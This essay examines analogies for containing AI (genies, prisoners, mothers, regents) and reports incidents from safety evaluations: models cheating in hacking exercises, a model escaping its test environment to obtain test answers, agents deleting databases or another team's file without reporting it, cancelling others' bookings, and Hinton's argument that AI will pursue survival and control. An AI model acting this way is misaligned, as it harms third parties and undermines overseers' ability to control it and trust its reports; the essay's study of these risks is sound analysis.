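Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ in how much access to the outside world they need. Overseers can restrict an oracle to a single narrow channel without losing much of its value. A genie has to act, so its overseers must give it at least as much access as the task requires, and a sovereign needs even more freedom.

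A genie seems safer than a sovereign because its owner can think between commands. Designers could also make it describe the likely results and ask for confirmation before it acts. But Bostrom points out that a sovereign could have the same preview, so this isn't an advantage specific to genies. The difference also shrinks when a command takes a long time to carry out. An AI agent that books a restaurant and reports back is clearly a genie, but one told to run a company for a year is close to a sovereign.

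### Would a clever machine know what was meant?

A wish can go wrong because the genie doesn't know what the wisher meant, or because it knows but follows the literal words anyway. People have disputed for more than a decade whether a superintelligence could fail in either way.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the idea of a superintelligent literal genie is incoherent. One scenario he disputes is that an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

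1. The AI in the scenario is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. An AI that intelligent would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are vague and its information is incomplete.
3. When its programmers object that the jars result from a design error, it would therefore have to consider that they might be right.
4. In the scenario it ignores them, so it isn't as intelligent as the scenario assumes.

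Loosemore thinks such an AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer. He also argues that these scenarios all assume one kind of design, in which a machine reasons with explicit logical statements and maximises a single number. He expects better behaviour from systems more like the brain, in which large numbers of weak constraints influence each other and context matters much more.

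Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand a request, probably better than the person who made it, but denied that understanding a purpose gives a machine any reason to serve it. A tax adviser can explain what a legislature meant by a rule and still help a client get around it. The programmers' protest shows that the machine has a goal they didn't intend, not that it has made a mistake about how to achieve that goal. Loosemore's third step works only if the machine treats its goal, and not just its reasoning, as something it could have got wrong.

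Programmers could try to build in that attitude, but Bensinger thought timing would be a problem, because they have to choose the goal for an early version that doesn't yet understand much. By the time the machine understands what they meant, it is already pursuing the goal they wrote. Telling it to adopt better values later doesn't avoid the problem, because they have to write that instruction in terms the early version can use.

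Bensinger's reply shows that a genie could know what people mean and not care, but not that such a genie is likely. It also assumes that programmers write down a goal before the machine can understand language. Developers of language models instead train a model on human writing first, which teaches it a great deal about what people mean, and then train it to behave as they want.

### What language models changed

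In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. Barnett agrees that they never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and doesn't claim that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cared about those values. The disagreement is about a further task, producing a usable measure of how good or bad an outcome is by human standards. A machine might understand people perfectly and still be no help with this if, for instance, it lied or said nothing.

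According to Barnett, GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally followed the intention behind an instruction. He says it did this about as well as an ordinary person, although people at MIRI used to describe the task as difficult. Barnett contrasts this with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares had called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

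Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He repeated this in a 2024 note added to the essay on wishes, where he also said that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. He meant the example to show how much information human values contain. He thinks this matters because developers have to get all of that information into an AI's goals, which is harder than getting it into the AI's knowledge.

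Another reply to Barnett was that a program can also find out what is good by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers, which nobody thinks solves the problem. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision and can't follow thousands of decisions a day, whereas developers can give a language model the full context and consult it at every step. But something still has to make the AI act on the answer. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, and thought the real difficulty was making this hold for much more powerful systems under much more pressure to get results.

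Tests of newer models give some evidence on whether knowing leads to caring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with rules about what they may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as breaking those rules, or going outside the task, to reach the goal by a shortcut. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating in its written reasoning, then took the action. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and carried it out anyway.

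That is close to Bensinger's genie, but in other runs, models refrained after the same kind of reasoning. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. An overseer can deal with misunderstandings by writing clearer rules, but clearer rules won't help with a model that knows it is breaking them.

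These results also count partly against Loosemore. Language models are neural networks, much closer to the brain-like systems he trusted than to the logical machines he criticised. They use context, which is probably why their everyday mistakes are much milder than putting people in jars. But some of them still pursue a result in ways that they can identify as unwanted.

### Two kinds of genie and how to score them

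In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (July 2026), Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan say they want to measure such behaviour in ordinary use. They define the genie coefficient as the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures how far a distribution of income is from perfect equality. The request includes everything a reasonable person would take it to mean, even if the user didn't mention it, as with an incomplete contract. People have to judge this, and there is no formula yet.

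They distinguish two ways for an agent to fail. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his wish, follows the literal request but delivers the wrong result. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes your phone number. A "golem" genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague in Jewish legend, delivers the right result but does damage along the way. Asked for a seat on a full flight, it breaks into the airline's booking system. An agent can fail in both ways on the same task. The categories exclude ordinary errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, and cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

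*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes three cases from that year. In April, an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all the backups. In July, an OpenAI model left its test environment to get the answers to its test. An August report described an agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

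The gym booking is the clearest example of a golem, since the user got the place and other people lost out. The test is a mixture, because the model pursued a high score when its developers wanted to know how able it was, and it also harmed another company. The April case fits less well, because deleting a database and its backups may just have been a bad mistake. Counting every harmful mistake as genie behaviour makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

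Their proposal for scoring agents has several parts:

- Give the agent tasks with tempting misreadings and shortcuts, including some tasks that it can't complete honestly.
- Use a sealed copy of a real system, with tools that the agent could misuse.
- Make the same request in different situations that call for different actions.
- Score the two kinds of failure separately and together, and judge an agent by its worst behaviour.
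- Weight each failure by the harm it would do.
- Test the same model with different amounts of freedom, to learn which limits actually keep it in line.
- Measure useful work as well, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions.

The weighting could reverse the ranking. Suppose one agent sends ten unwanted emails, with a harm of 1 each, and another deletes one database, with a harm of 1,000. The second agent has a tenth as many failures but a hundred times the weighted harm.

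But the proposed tests resemble the one that went wrong in July. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the model from hacking, to measure what the model could do, and relied on isolation to keep the test safe. A reader of Schneier and Raghavan objected that testers who tempt a capable agent will keep having such accidents. Testers can reduce the risk by simulating the whole system, but a simulation may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

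### An escape without a wish to escape

The July incident fits the prisoner analogy in that the model escaped its containment. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was trying to get free. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan quote OpenAI's description of the model as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. It was pursuing the task its developers had assigned, and the answers happened to be outside its containment.

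This removes a premise that Vinge's argument seemed to need, that the captive wants to get out of the house. The July case shows that having a task that is easier to finish from outside can be enough. An overseer can't rule out such an escape by showing that an AI is content where it is, or prevent it by screening for malicious instructions, since the instructions in this case were harmless. It would help to give the AI tasks that it can complete honestly with what is in the box. When AISI mistakenly set up an exercise that was impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the institute's own testing systems.

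Such incidents seem rare as a share of all tests. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model had got into another organisation's systems, according to a Register report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier and Raghavan's essay. That is one incident per 47,000 runs, slightly above the rate at which prisoners escape from escorted journeys in England and Wales.

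In September, as Constantin reported, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got out of a sandbox. Like an off switch in Wiener's bottle factory, a pause can be used only after somebody notices the problem.

### Who gave the genie the keys?

EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a programmer's blog post, objects that the genie coefficient measures the wrong thing. The blogger argues that people have been trying to measure whether AI follows a user's intent since ChatGPT appeared, and that the real fault is "unobserved authority". A person knows without being told that fetching coffee shouldn't involve buying a plantation, yet nobody gives that person full control of a computer, a bank login and vague instructions to do whatever is necessary.

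The dispute is clearest in a case both sides discuss. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to track down a stray scroll bar on a web page. It found the fault, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server. Schneier and Raghavan treat this as a harmless example of behaviour that could easily go wrong. EHO Musings asks why the agent had permission to do any of it. The blogger would tell an agent to find the cause and propose the smallest reasonable fix, and would then approve a three-line change. On this view, a good benchmark would test whether an agent asks before taking an unauthorised step with serious consequences.

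The blogger's advice is sound, and it is a form of containment, because an agent without the means to cancel other people's bookings can't do so however it reads a request. But someone who approves every step does much of the work that the agent was supposed to save, and approval does little good when the approver can't follow the proposal. The blogger also admits that harmless choices are hard to separate from the ones that need approval. Telling them apart requires the same sense of what a reasonable person would want that the genie coefficient is meant to test.

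EHO Musings is less fair in claiming that Schneier and Raghavan rely only on clearer instructions and better alignment. They say that genie behaviour is a property of the model and its harness together, the harness being the ordinary code that decides which tools the model can use and how freely. They also propose tests that vary this freedom, which would show how much difference the blogger's restrictions make.

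Readers also disputed Schneier and Raghavan's suggestion in their essay that users should be legally responsible only for the plain intent of a request, and not if the AI acts against that intent. One reader compared this to a company that builds a bridge from steel it knows is unreliable, then argues that it never intended a collapse. The comparison is a good reason to hold people responsible for how much authority they give an agent, even when their request was innocent.

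### Is genie behaviour inevitable?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that literal-mindedness does not come with capability the way it comes with magic in Wiener's fables. If it did, every powerful model should show it to a similar degree. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

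Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers much of what Schneier and Raghavan wanted to measure. It includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

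The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and rates differ widely even between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training have a large effect. So developers can apparently do a lot about this behaviour, unlike the characters in the fables, who can't train the monkey's paw.

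But nobody has shown that the rate can reach zero. Every model that AISI tested in its hacking exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time, and AISI's counts leave out any attempts that its monitoring missed. Gray Swan's scenarios are tests, so the rate in everyday use could be higher or lower than 0.8 per cent.

A good score on one test may also be a poor guide to behavior on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer went out of bounds in simulated hacking exercises more often than two older OpenAI models had. AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block such activity, and OpenAI may have improved the later version. Even so, a model could learn to avoid shortcuts in office work without learning to avoid them in hacking exercises.

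Publishing the rates may improve them, because AI companies compete over benchmarks, but it could also lead developers to train for the test. One reader of Schneier and Raghavan found it ironic to control machines that pursue targets too aggressively by giving their makers a target too. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on, but developers can still aim for low scores on similar tests.

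The rate also doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. AISI expects the consequences to grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because they may find shortcuts that do more harm and are harder to detect. An agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs may be more dangerous than one that cheats in 62.8 per cent if the first can delete a company's backups and the second can only book gym classes.

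## What do the comparisons assume the captive wants?

Prisoners usually want to leave, and many resent the people who keep them in. When a contained AI is compared to a prisoner, listeners assume it has the same motives because of what they know about people, even though no one has argued that it does. But an AI agent that deletes a company's backups while trying to finish a job needn't be hostile to the company.

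Much of what they know has no obvious counterpart in an AI. A prisoner had a life outside and misses it. The Canadian escapes often followed bad news, such as a death in the family. An AI built and trained inside a container has no earlier life to go back to. It might still try to get out, but it would have to be for a different reason.

### Freedom, tasks and habits

An AI could resist limits because it values freedom, because the limits get in the way of its task, or because it has learned from human writing that captives resist. Suppose it has finished its task and someone leaves the door open. An AI that valued freedom would go. One that cared only about the task would have no reason to. One that was following habits learned from text might stay or go, depending on how closely the situation resembled an escape story.

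The argument from tasks applies even if the AI has no feelings about captivity. Most tasks are easier for an agent that is still running and has plenty of resources, so an agent with almost any goal may try to stay running and keep its resources. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, often makes this argument. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, though a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. But Hinton thinks an AI much smarter than us would often take control anyway, because that is how to get things done. The OpenAI model that left its test environment in July 2026 fits this pattern on a small scale. The argument is weaker for short tasks, since an agent with an hour's work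 gains little by securing its survival for the next ten years.

Hinton has also described how an AI could pick up habits from text. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he compares training an AI to raising a child, who learns mainly by copying, and complains that chatbots' training data includes the diaries of serial killers. That data presumably also includes prison memoirs and many stories about machines that escape.

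There is some evidence that models pick up human reactions to setbacks. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, point out that human writing records every attitude to failure, from being crushed by it to barely noticing it. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model expressed more frustration, broke more rules and read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. They also cite an experiment in which researchers raised a model's rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent by strengthening its internal activity associated with desperation, without changing its goal or situation. Reactions that arise without such interference are weaker, and the Gemma test measured cheating, not escape. Still, a model's goal doesn't seem to explain everything it does under pressure.

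The prison comparison supports only the assumption that the captive wants freedom, and its evidence comes from humans. If the problem is habits that an AI learns in training, prison stories matter as training material, however good or bad they are as analogies. The best prison example of a captive with a task is probably El Chapo, who ran much of his cartel from his cell.

An overseer who gets the motive wrong may choose the wrong remedy. Better treatment might placate a captive that resents its confinement, but would do nothing about one that needs a file from another computer. If the captive is acting out of habit, different training might help. Jhaveri and colleagues reduced Gemma's frustration and its rule-breaking by training it further on solutions it had narrated itself.

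### Hinton's toddlers and mothers

On 12 August 2025, Hinton spoke at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He had earlier put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Egan's CNN article *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton said technology companies were wrong to try to keep humans dominant and AI submissive. He argued that AI systems would be much smarter than people and would find ways around this, and that they might control us as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes a longer version of the comparison, in which you are in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and work for them.

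Hinton then said that any smart AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He thought people couldn't suppress these by force, so he wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" that would make it care about people even after it surpassed them. A mother and her baby, he said, are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Instinct and social pressure both lead mothers to care for their babies. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build anything similar, but he saw no other good outcome, because he expected that an AI that didn't parent people would replace them. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he also saw room for international cooperation, because every country wants AI that supports people rather than replacing them.

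Hinton uses the toddlers and the mother for different purposes. He uses the toddlers to argue that limits will fail, because a captive can get the people who enforce them to give way. That claim is about the adult's ability and doesn't show what the adult would want. An adult who was fond of the children might use the candy only to get them away from a busy road. Hinton therefore needs the subgoals to explain why an AI would use its advantage at all.

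The mother is free to leave the nursery, and the baby is safe because she doesn't want to. So the comparison is no evidence about whether confinement works, and an overseer who accepts it has to ask what the AI will do once it can leave, rather than whether it can. Bostrom thought confinement could still be useful early on, and Hinton hasn't given up on it either. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

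### Regents, managers and specialists

Whether the mother and baby are the only model depends on what "control" means. A baby can make its mother get up at three in the morning, but it can't choose where they live or refuse a vaccination. The mother serves the baby's interests as she understands them. If that counts as control, so should several other relationships between adults and children, or between experts and everyone else.

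| Less able and abler side | What keeps the abler side in check | Would it work on a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Child monarch and regent | Law, rival nobles, and the fact that the child will grow up | Humans would not grow up to match it |
| Owners and an expert manager | Pay, auditors, courts and the threat of dismissal | Only while people can judge its results and still dismiss it |
| Voters and specialists | Rival specialists, journalists and elections | Possibly, if rival AIs would expose one another |
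| Baby and mother | Her own care, backed by relatives and the law | Only if developers can build in the care |

Some regents have handed over power and others have seized it. Louis XV of France became king at five, in 1715. His regent, the Duke of Orléans, would probably have inherited the throne if the boy had died, but handed over power when the king came of age. In England in 1483, the twelve-year-old Edward V had his uncle Richard as protector. Richard took the crown within three months, and the boy disappeared in the Tower of London. The two children were about equally helpless, so the difference lay in the adults' motives and in what other powerful adults would let them do.

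Company owners often can't judge a manager's decisions, so they tie the manager's pay to profits and hire auditors to check the accounts. This usually works well enough for strangers to buy shares. It failed at the energy company Enron, where executives hid huge debts and the auditors, who earned large fees from the company, approved the accounts. Voters who couldn't design a reactor can still decide whether their country has nuclear power, partly because engineers who think a design is unsafe can tell them so.

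These cases refute Hinton if he means that less able people never direct more able ones. But they offer little comfort, because other people about as able as the regent, the manager or the engineer usually do much of the checking. The gap in ability is also narrow, since a shareholder who can't read a balance sheet may be the manager's equal at everything else. Humans overseeing a superintelligence would have no human allies as able as it is, and if they used AI allies, they would again have to ask whether those allies were loyal.

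The mother is unusual in how much of the check on her comes from inside her, though Hinton concedes that she also faces some social pressure. In the Nobel interview, where he had already used the example, he added that there is "not much difference in intelligence" between mother and baby. The intelligence gap in the example is therefore much smaller than the one he wants to apply it to.

### Who knows how to build a mother?

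Evolution produced maternal care over a very long time, and nobody knows how to engineer it, as Hinton acknowledges. In his account, reported by Zhao (2025), a human mother looks after her baby because she can't bear the sound of it crying, hormones reward her for nurturing it, and she genuinely cares. At least the hormones have no direct equivalent in a computer. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human care depends on chemistry and physiology that machines lack, so a machine could at best simulate it. A reliable simulation would be good enough for safety, but Boran worries that it might not last once the incentives changed.

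Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the idea was a simpler version of one he had promoted for years. According to The Decoder, he proposed AI whose architecture allows it to act only towards set goals and within guardrails, which would be its equivalent of instincts. The guardrails would include empathy, subservience to humans and many small rules, such as not running people over. But long lists of small rules have the weakness that Arbital described, since a capable system may find an option that none of them covers. Somebody would also have to define empathy precisely enough to build it in.

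LeCun also notes that parental instincts lead people to protect cute animals of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. That suggests evolution attached care to signs of helplessness rather than to offspring themselves. Small birds feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size for a similar reason. If developers attached an AI's care to smiles or approving messages, the AI might, like a genie, produce those signs while neglecting the people.

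Evolution also took many attempts to produce reliable parents. Countless infants died in the process, and the species survived. Prison services have had many attempts too, but Hinton's plan might not allow for many.

Care would also have to survive in an AI that can change itself. At Ai4, Hinton said that most caring AIs wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop, but an AI whose care was slightly misdirected would have the same reason to keep it that way. Hinton now seems less sure. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, in October 2026 he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would persist in a system able to rewrite its own code.

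Other critics object to the relationship itself. Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women, and adds that the concept of maternal instinct is itself questionable. She favors governance and accountability instead. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN that he had framed the problem wrongly and that nobody should give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred collaboration between humans and AI to instilling human values.

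Li's objection holds even if the engineering succeeds. A good mother takes scissors away from her child and puts a gate at the top of the stairs. A superintelligence that cared for us in this way would confine humans for their own safety.

### Would confinement wrong the captive?

The prison comparison brings in a moral assumption as well as a motive. People accept that a prisoner should stay locked up because a court has found them guilty of a crime, but a newly built AI has committed none. Tegmark's kindergartners and the Roanoke mice encourage sympathy for the captive instead, because the captive in those stories is you, and you are innocent. Neither reaction is evidence about whether an AI has interests that confinement could harm.

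In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Sims argue that AI safety and AI welfare may conflict, since overseers rely on confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown, each of which would on the face of it harm a being with interests. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future systems may have welfare and that restricting their behaviour could then harm them, particularly if they have desires. On that view, what the captive wants matters morally as well as practically. An AI that wants only to finish its task may lose little in a container where it can do so. Developers could also train the wish for freedom out of an AI, but many people would think it wrong to do that to a person.

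Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply to people in AI safety who fear that rights for AI would outlaw emergency shutdown. They ask what US law should do if some future AI qualified as a natural person with a right to go on existing, and don't propose rights for current systems. Humans would keep their own right to protection from catastrophic harm, and courts already balance such rights in cases of quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention, which all restrict people who may have done nothing wrong. Alexander and Simon distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys the system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its weights and current state so it can resume. They think the law would allow the off-switch in almost every case relevant to safety, subject to regular review.

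Suspension also avoids a problem with detaining a very fast mind. Vinge's captive would live through millennia during a one-day hearing, but a suspended program would experience none of it. However, the reply is a better justification for switching an AI off than for keeping it in a box and putting it to work. Health authorities don't quarantine people for their labour. A developer who confines an AI for that purpose is more like the officials who ran the sharashkas, where prisoners designed bombers. The developer also created the danger that the confinement is meant to prevent, whereas a health authority normally didn't create the disease.

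Other replies deny that safety and welfare mostly conflict. *Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best measures serve both, and that an AI with no way to cooperate with people may rightly conclude that it has to hide, escape or fight. Jhaveri and colleagues want developers to monitor welfare-like states for safety reasons, whatever their moral importance, because these states affect how a model behaves.

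None of this settles whether containment works. Prisons have held innocent people for decades, and a container that wrongs no one can still fail. But moral beliefs can affect security, because a guard convinced that the captive is suffering may open the door, even if the captive feels nothing. The same could happen with AI guards. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an AI that regards confinement as a harm may have a motive to shield another AI from its overseers, though nobody has established such a link in current models.

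## When is an analogy about containment good evidence?

Anyone arguing about a contained AI can choose an analogy whose main figure already has the motive they need. A prisoner usually wants to escape the guards, a mother wants to protect her baby, and a genie doesn't care what its master meant. Barnett (2024) complains in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that people often choose analogies this way, for the picture they evoke, and that listeners then mistake the picture for a model of how AI works.

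### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever?

Barnett's main example comes from a podcast interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She compared developing an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you brought it up. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows a well-raised AI could turn on people. It doesn't show that this is likely, because a well-raised retriever seldom attacks anyone.

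Which animal is the better comparison depends on what matters for the conclusion. Breeders made retrievers gentle by choosing which dogs to breed over many generations, and developers similarly choose which models to keep. But unlike a dog, a capable AI might behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. And neither animal is cleverer than its owner, so neither comparison is much evidence about containing an AI far cleverer than we are.

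Barnett thinks people use analogies for three purposes:

1. To explain an unfamiliar idea.
2. To give somebody a picture of a thing.
3. To supply an example from a reference class, a group of comparable cases from which one can estimate a base rate.

He considers analogies of the first two kinds poor arguments, even when they are good explanations. An example from a reference class is also weak evidence until somebody has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the image the analogy is meant to evoke. For the prisoner analogy, that means counting the inmates who never escaped as well as those who did, such as El Chapo, as prison statistics do.

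Barnett would replace most analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He also describes the future he expects, though he says the description isn't an argument. In it, people train AI systems on human culture, select them for being helpful and work alongside them, and oversight increases as the systems have larger effects. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of 2024 trends.

David Manheim replied that such extrapolation is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Someone who extends a trend assumes that the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter, and calling this "straightforward" suggests that a steady trend is easier to justify than a sudden change. Manheim thought that an explicit analogy at least makes the argument clear. He is right that extrapolation also depends on a judgement of similarity, but a trend with numbers can be checked, and may prove wrong,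 within a year. Barnett's description had no numbers, and Manheim pointed out that it made no concrete predictions.

Another reader, Chris Leong, thought that giving up analogies would be a losing strategy because most people need something concrete. Leong suggested that writers pair the analogy they favour with a plausible rival, then explain why AI is closer to one or where it falls between them. Leong thought the podcast had roughly done this, since the host, Rob Wiblin, mentioned people who see AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that few thoughtful optimists see it that way. A pair is therefore useful only if the other side would accept the analogy chosen to represent its view. The brilliant prisoner might be paired with an employee who has restricted access to a company's systems. Most employees never try to get round such restrictions, and the company wants their work.

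### Can any precedent be dismissed?

Barnett's search for all the relevant cases requires people to agree on which cases are relevant. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, argues that people who fear AI can dismiss any precedent by imagining a stronger AI. If somebody points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they can reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population.

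AgentMa describes three ways people can dismiss any precedent for containing superintelligence. They can treat superintelligence as unlike any past case, assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, or describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from the precedent in whatever way they need. No observation could then change their minds. AgentMa thinks this explains why people who know the same facts can put the risk at anything from 1 to 50 per cent.

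The complaint is fair against anyone who answers every prison statistic with "a superintelligence would find a way". But some precedents don't apply. Vivek S, who replied to the essay, pointed out that the fact that electricity, television and the internet didn't automate all human mental work is a poor reason to think AI won't. AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing it.

A good objection to a precedent specifies which mechanism differs. Physicists once understood heat conduction by comparing it to a flowing fluid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. In the prison case, someone could object that guards can understand an escape plan once a colleague explains it, whereas people might not understand a superintelligence's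 plan even after an explanation. Unlike "It would find a way", this objection is specific enough to investigate, for example with the gaps that researchers build between weak and strong models.

AgentMa argued that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even worse. An account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent replied, in a comment on *But AI is Different*, that this makes it just as hard to know that AI belongs with coerced populations as to know that it doesn't. The account concluded that wide uncertainty favours caution when one kind of mistake would be much worse than the other. The point about uncertainty seems right, but how much caution it justifies also depends on what would be lost by being cautious.

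### Friendly chatbots and poisoned cookies

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attack arguments by story more forcefully. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables instead of evidence. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence to prove the point, but they say that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should also make predictions about existing models. Otherwise, they say, nothing could show the theory to be wrong.

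Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say something similar about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody seriously suspects poison without specific evidence.

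The example of a colleague offering cookies works because people have eaten many cookies from colleagues, and almost none were poisoned. Nobody has a base rate like that for minds much more capable than their overseers. The colleague also hasn't been trained in a way that rewarded looking generous. Still, the example is a good answer to anyone who treats the mere possibility of a hidden motive as evidence for one.

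*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply signed S.K., argues that no known model could yet survive without people or take over the world. If so, both sides should expect to have seen no takeover attempts, and the lack of them can't do much to settle the argument.

How strongly friendly chatbots count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory depends on how likely the theory made them. Suppose you give the theory a 50 per cent chance of being true and think friendly chatbots were 99 per cent likely if it is false. Seeing them should lower your estimate to about 48 per cent if the theory made them 90 per cent likely, but to about 9 per cent if it made them only 10 per cent likely. The two sides disagree about what the theory predicted in advance. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or expect them to be so easy to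 make friendly, and then said that the theory had been compatible with them all along.

Other critics objected to the demand for experiments. One argued that if a danger appears only in very capable systems, reasoning about it in advance is legitimate, and asking for data from weaker systems misses the point. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disputes about AI risk, describes the same disagreement between Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. It traces their dispute to whether the arguments for the risk have any testable content and, separately, whether the story of how an AI would escape is coherent.

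Claims about containment are easier to test than most others in this debate, because developers already keep weaker AIs in containers. For example, we can test whether a model will leave its container if its task is easier to finish outside, and one did in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. But that incident doesn't show which camp is right, because Barnett and colleagues had already said that the most plausible risks were ones with precedents in current models, such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Breaking out of a container to find the answers to a test is a form of reward hacking.

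### Do hopeful comparisons pass the same tests?

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by building them, watching them fail and improving the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered that it doesn't matter how slowly dragons grow up if they all roast you once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this because dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. But they support their own view with an example that is also imaginary, a programme of human genetic engineering in which people correct problems over many generations before the enhanced humans become too powerful to resist.

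Cars and planes are also selectively chosen examples. Asbestos and leaded petrol harmed people for decades, and many countries eventually banned them because nobody could make them safe. A full list of relevant technologies would include them. Barnett and colleagues have better evidence from AI itself. They report that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released models, noticed problems and fixed them. This shows that fixing problems after release has worked on models that couldn't stop anyone from fixing them.

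Optimists can also make their reference class too flexible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. Gradual change can still end in something unprecedented. If an optimist says both that a sandbox escape helps developers improve containment and that the absence of escapes shows containment works, no result would count against the view. To avoid this, the optimist would have to say in advance how many escapes, or how serious an escape, would show that the repairs aren't keeping up.

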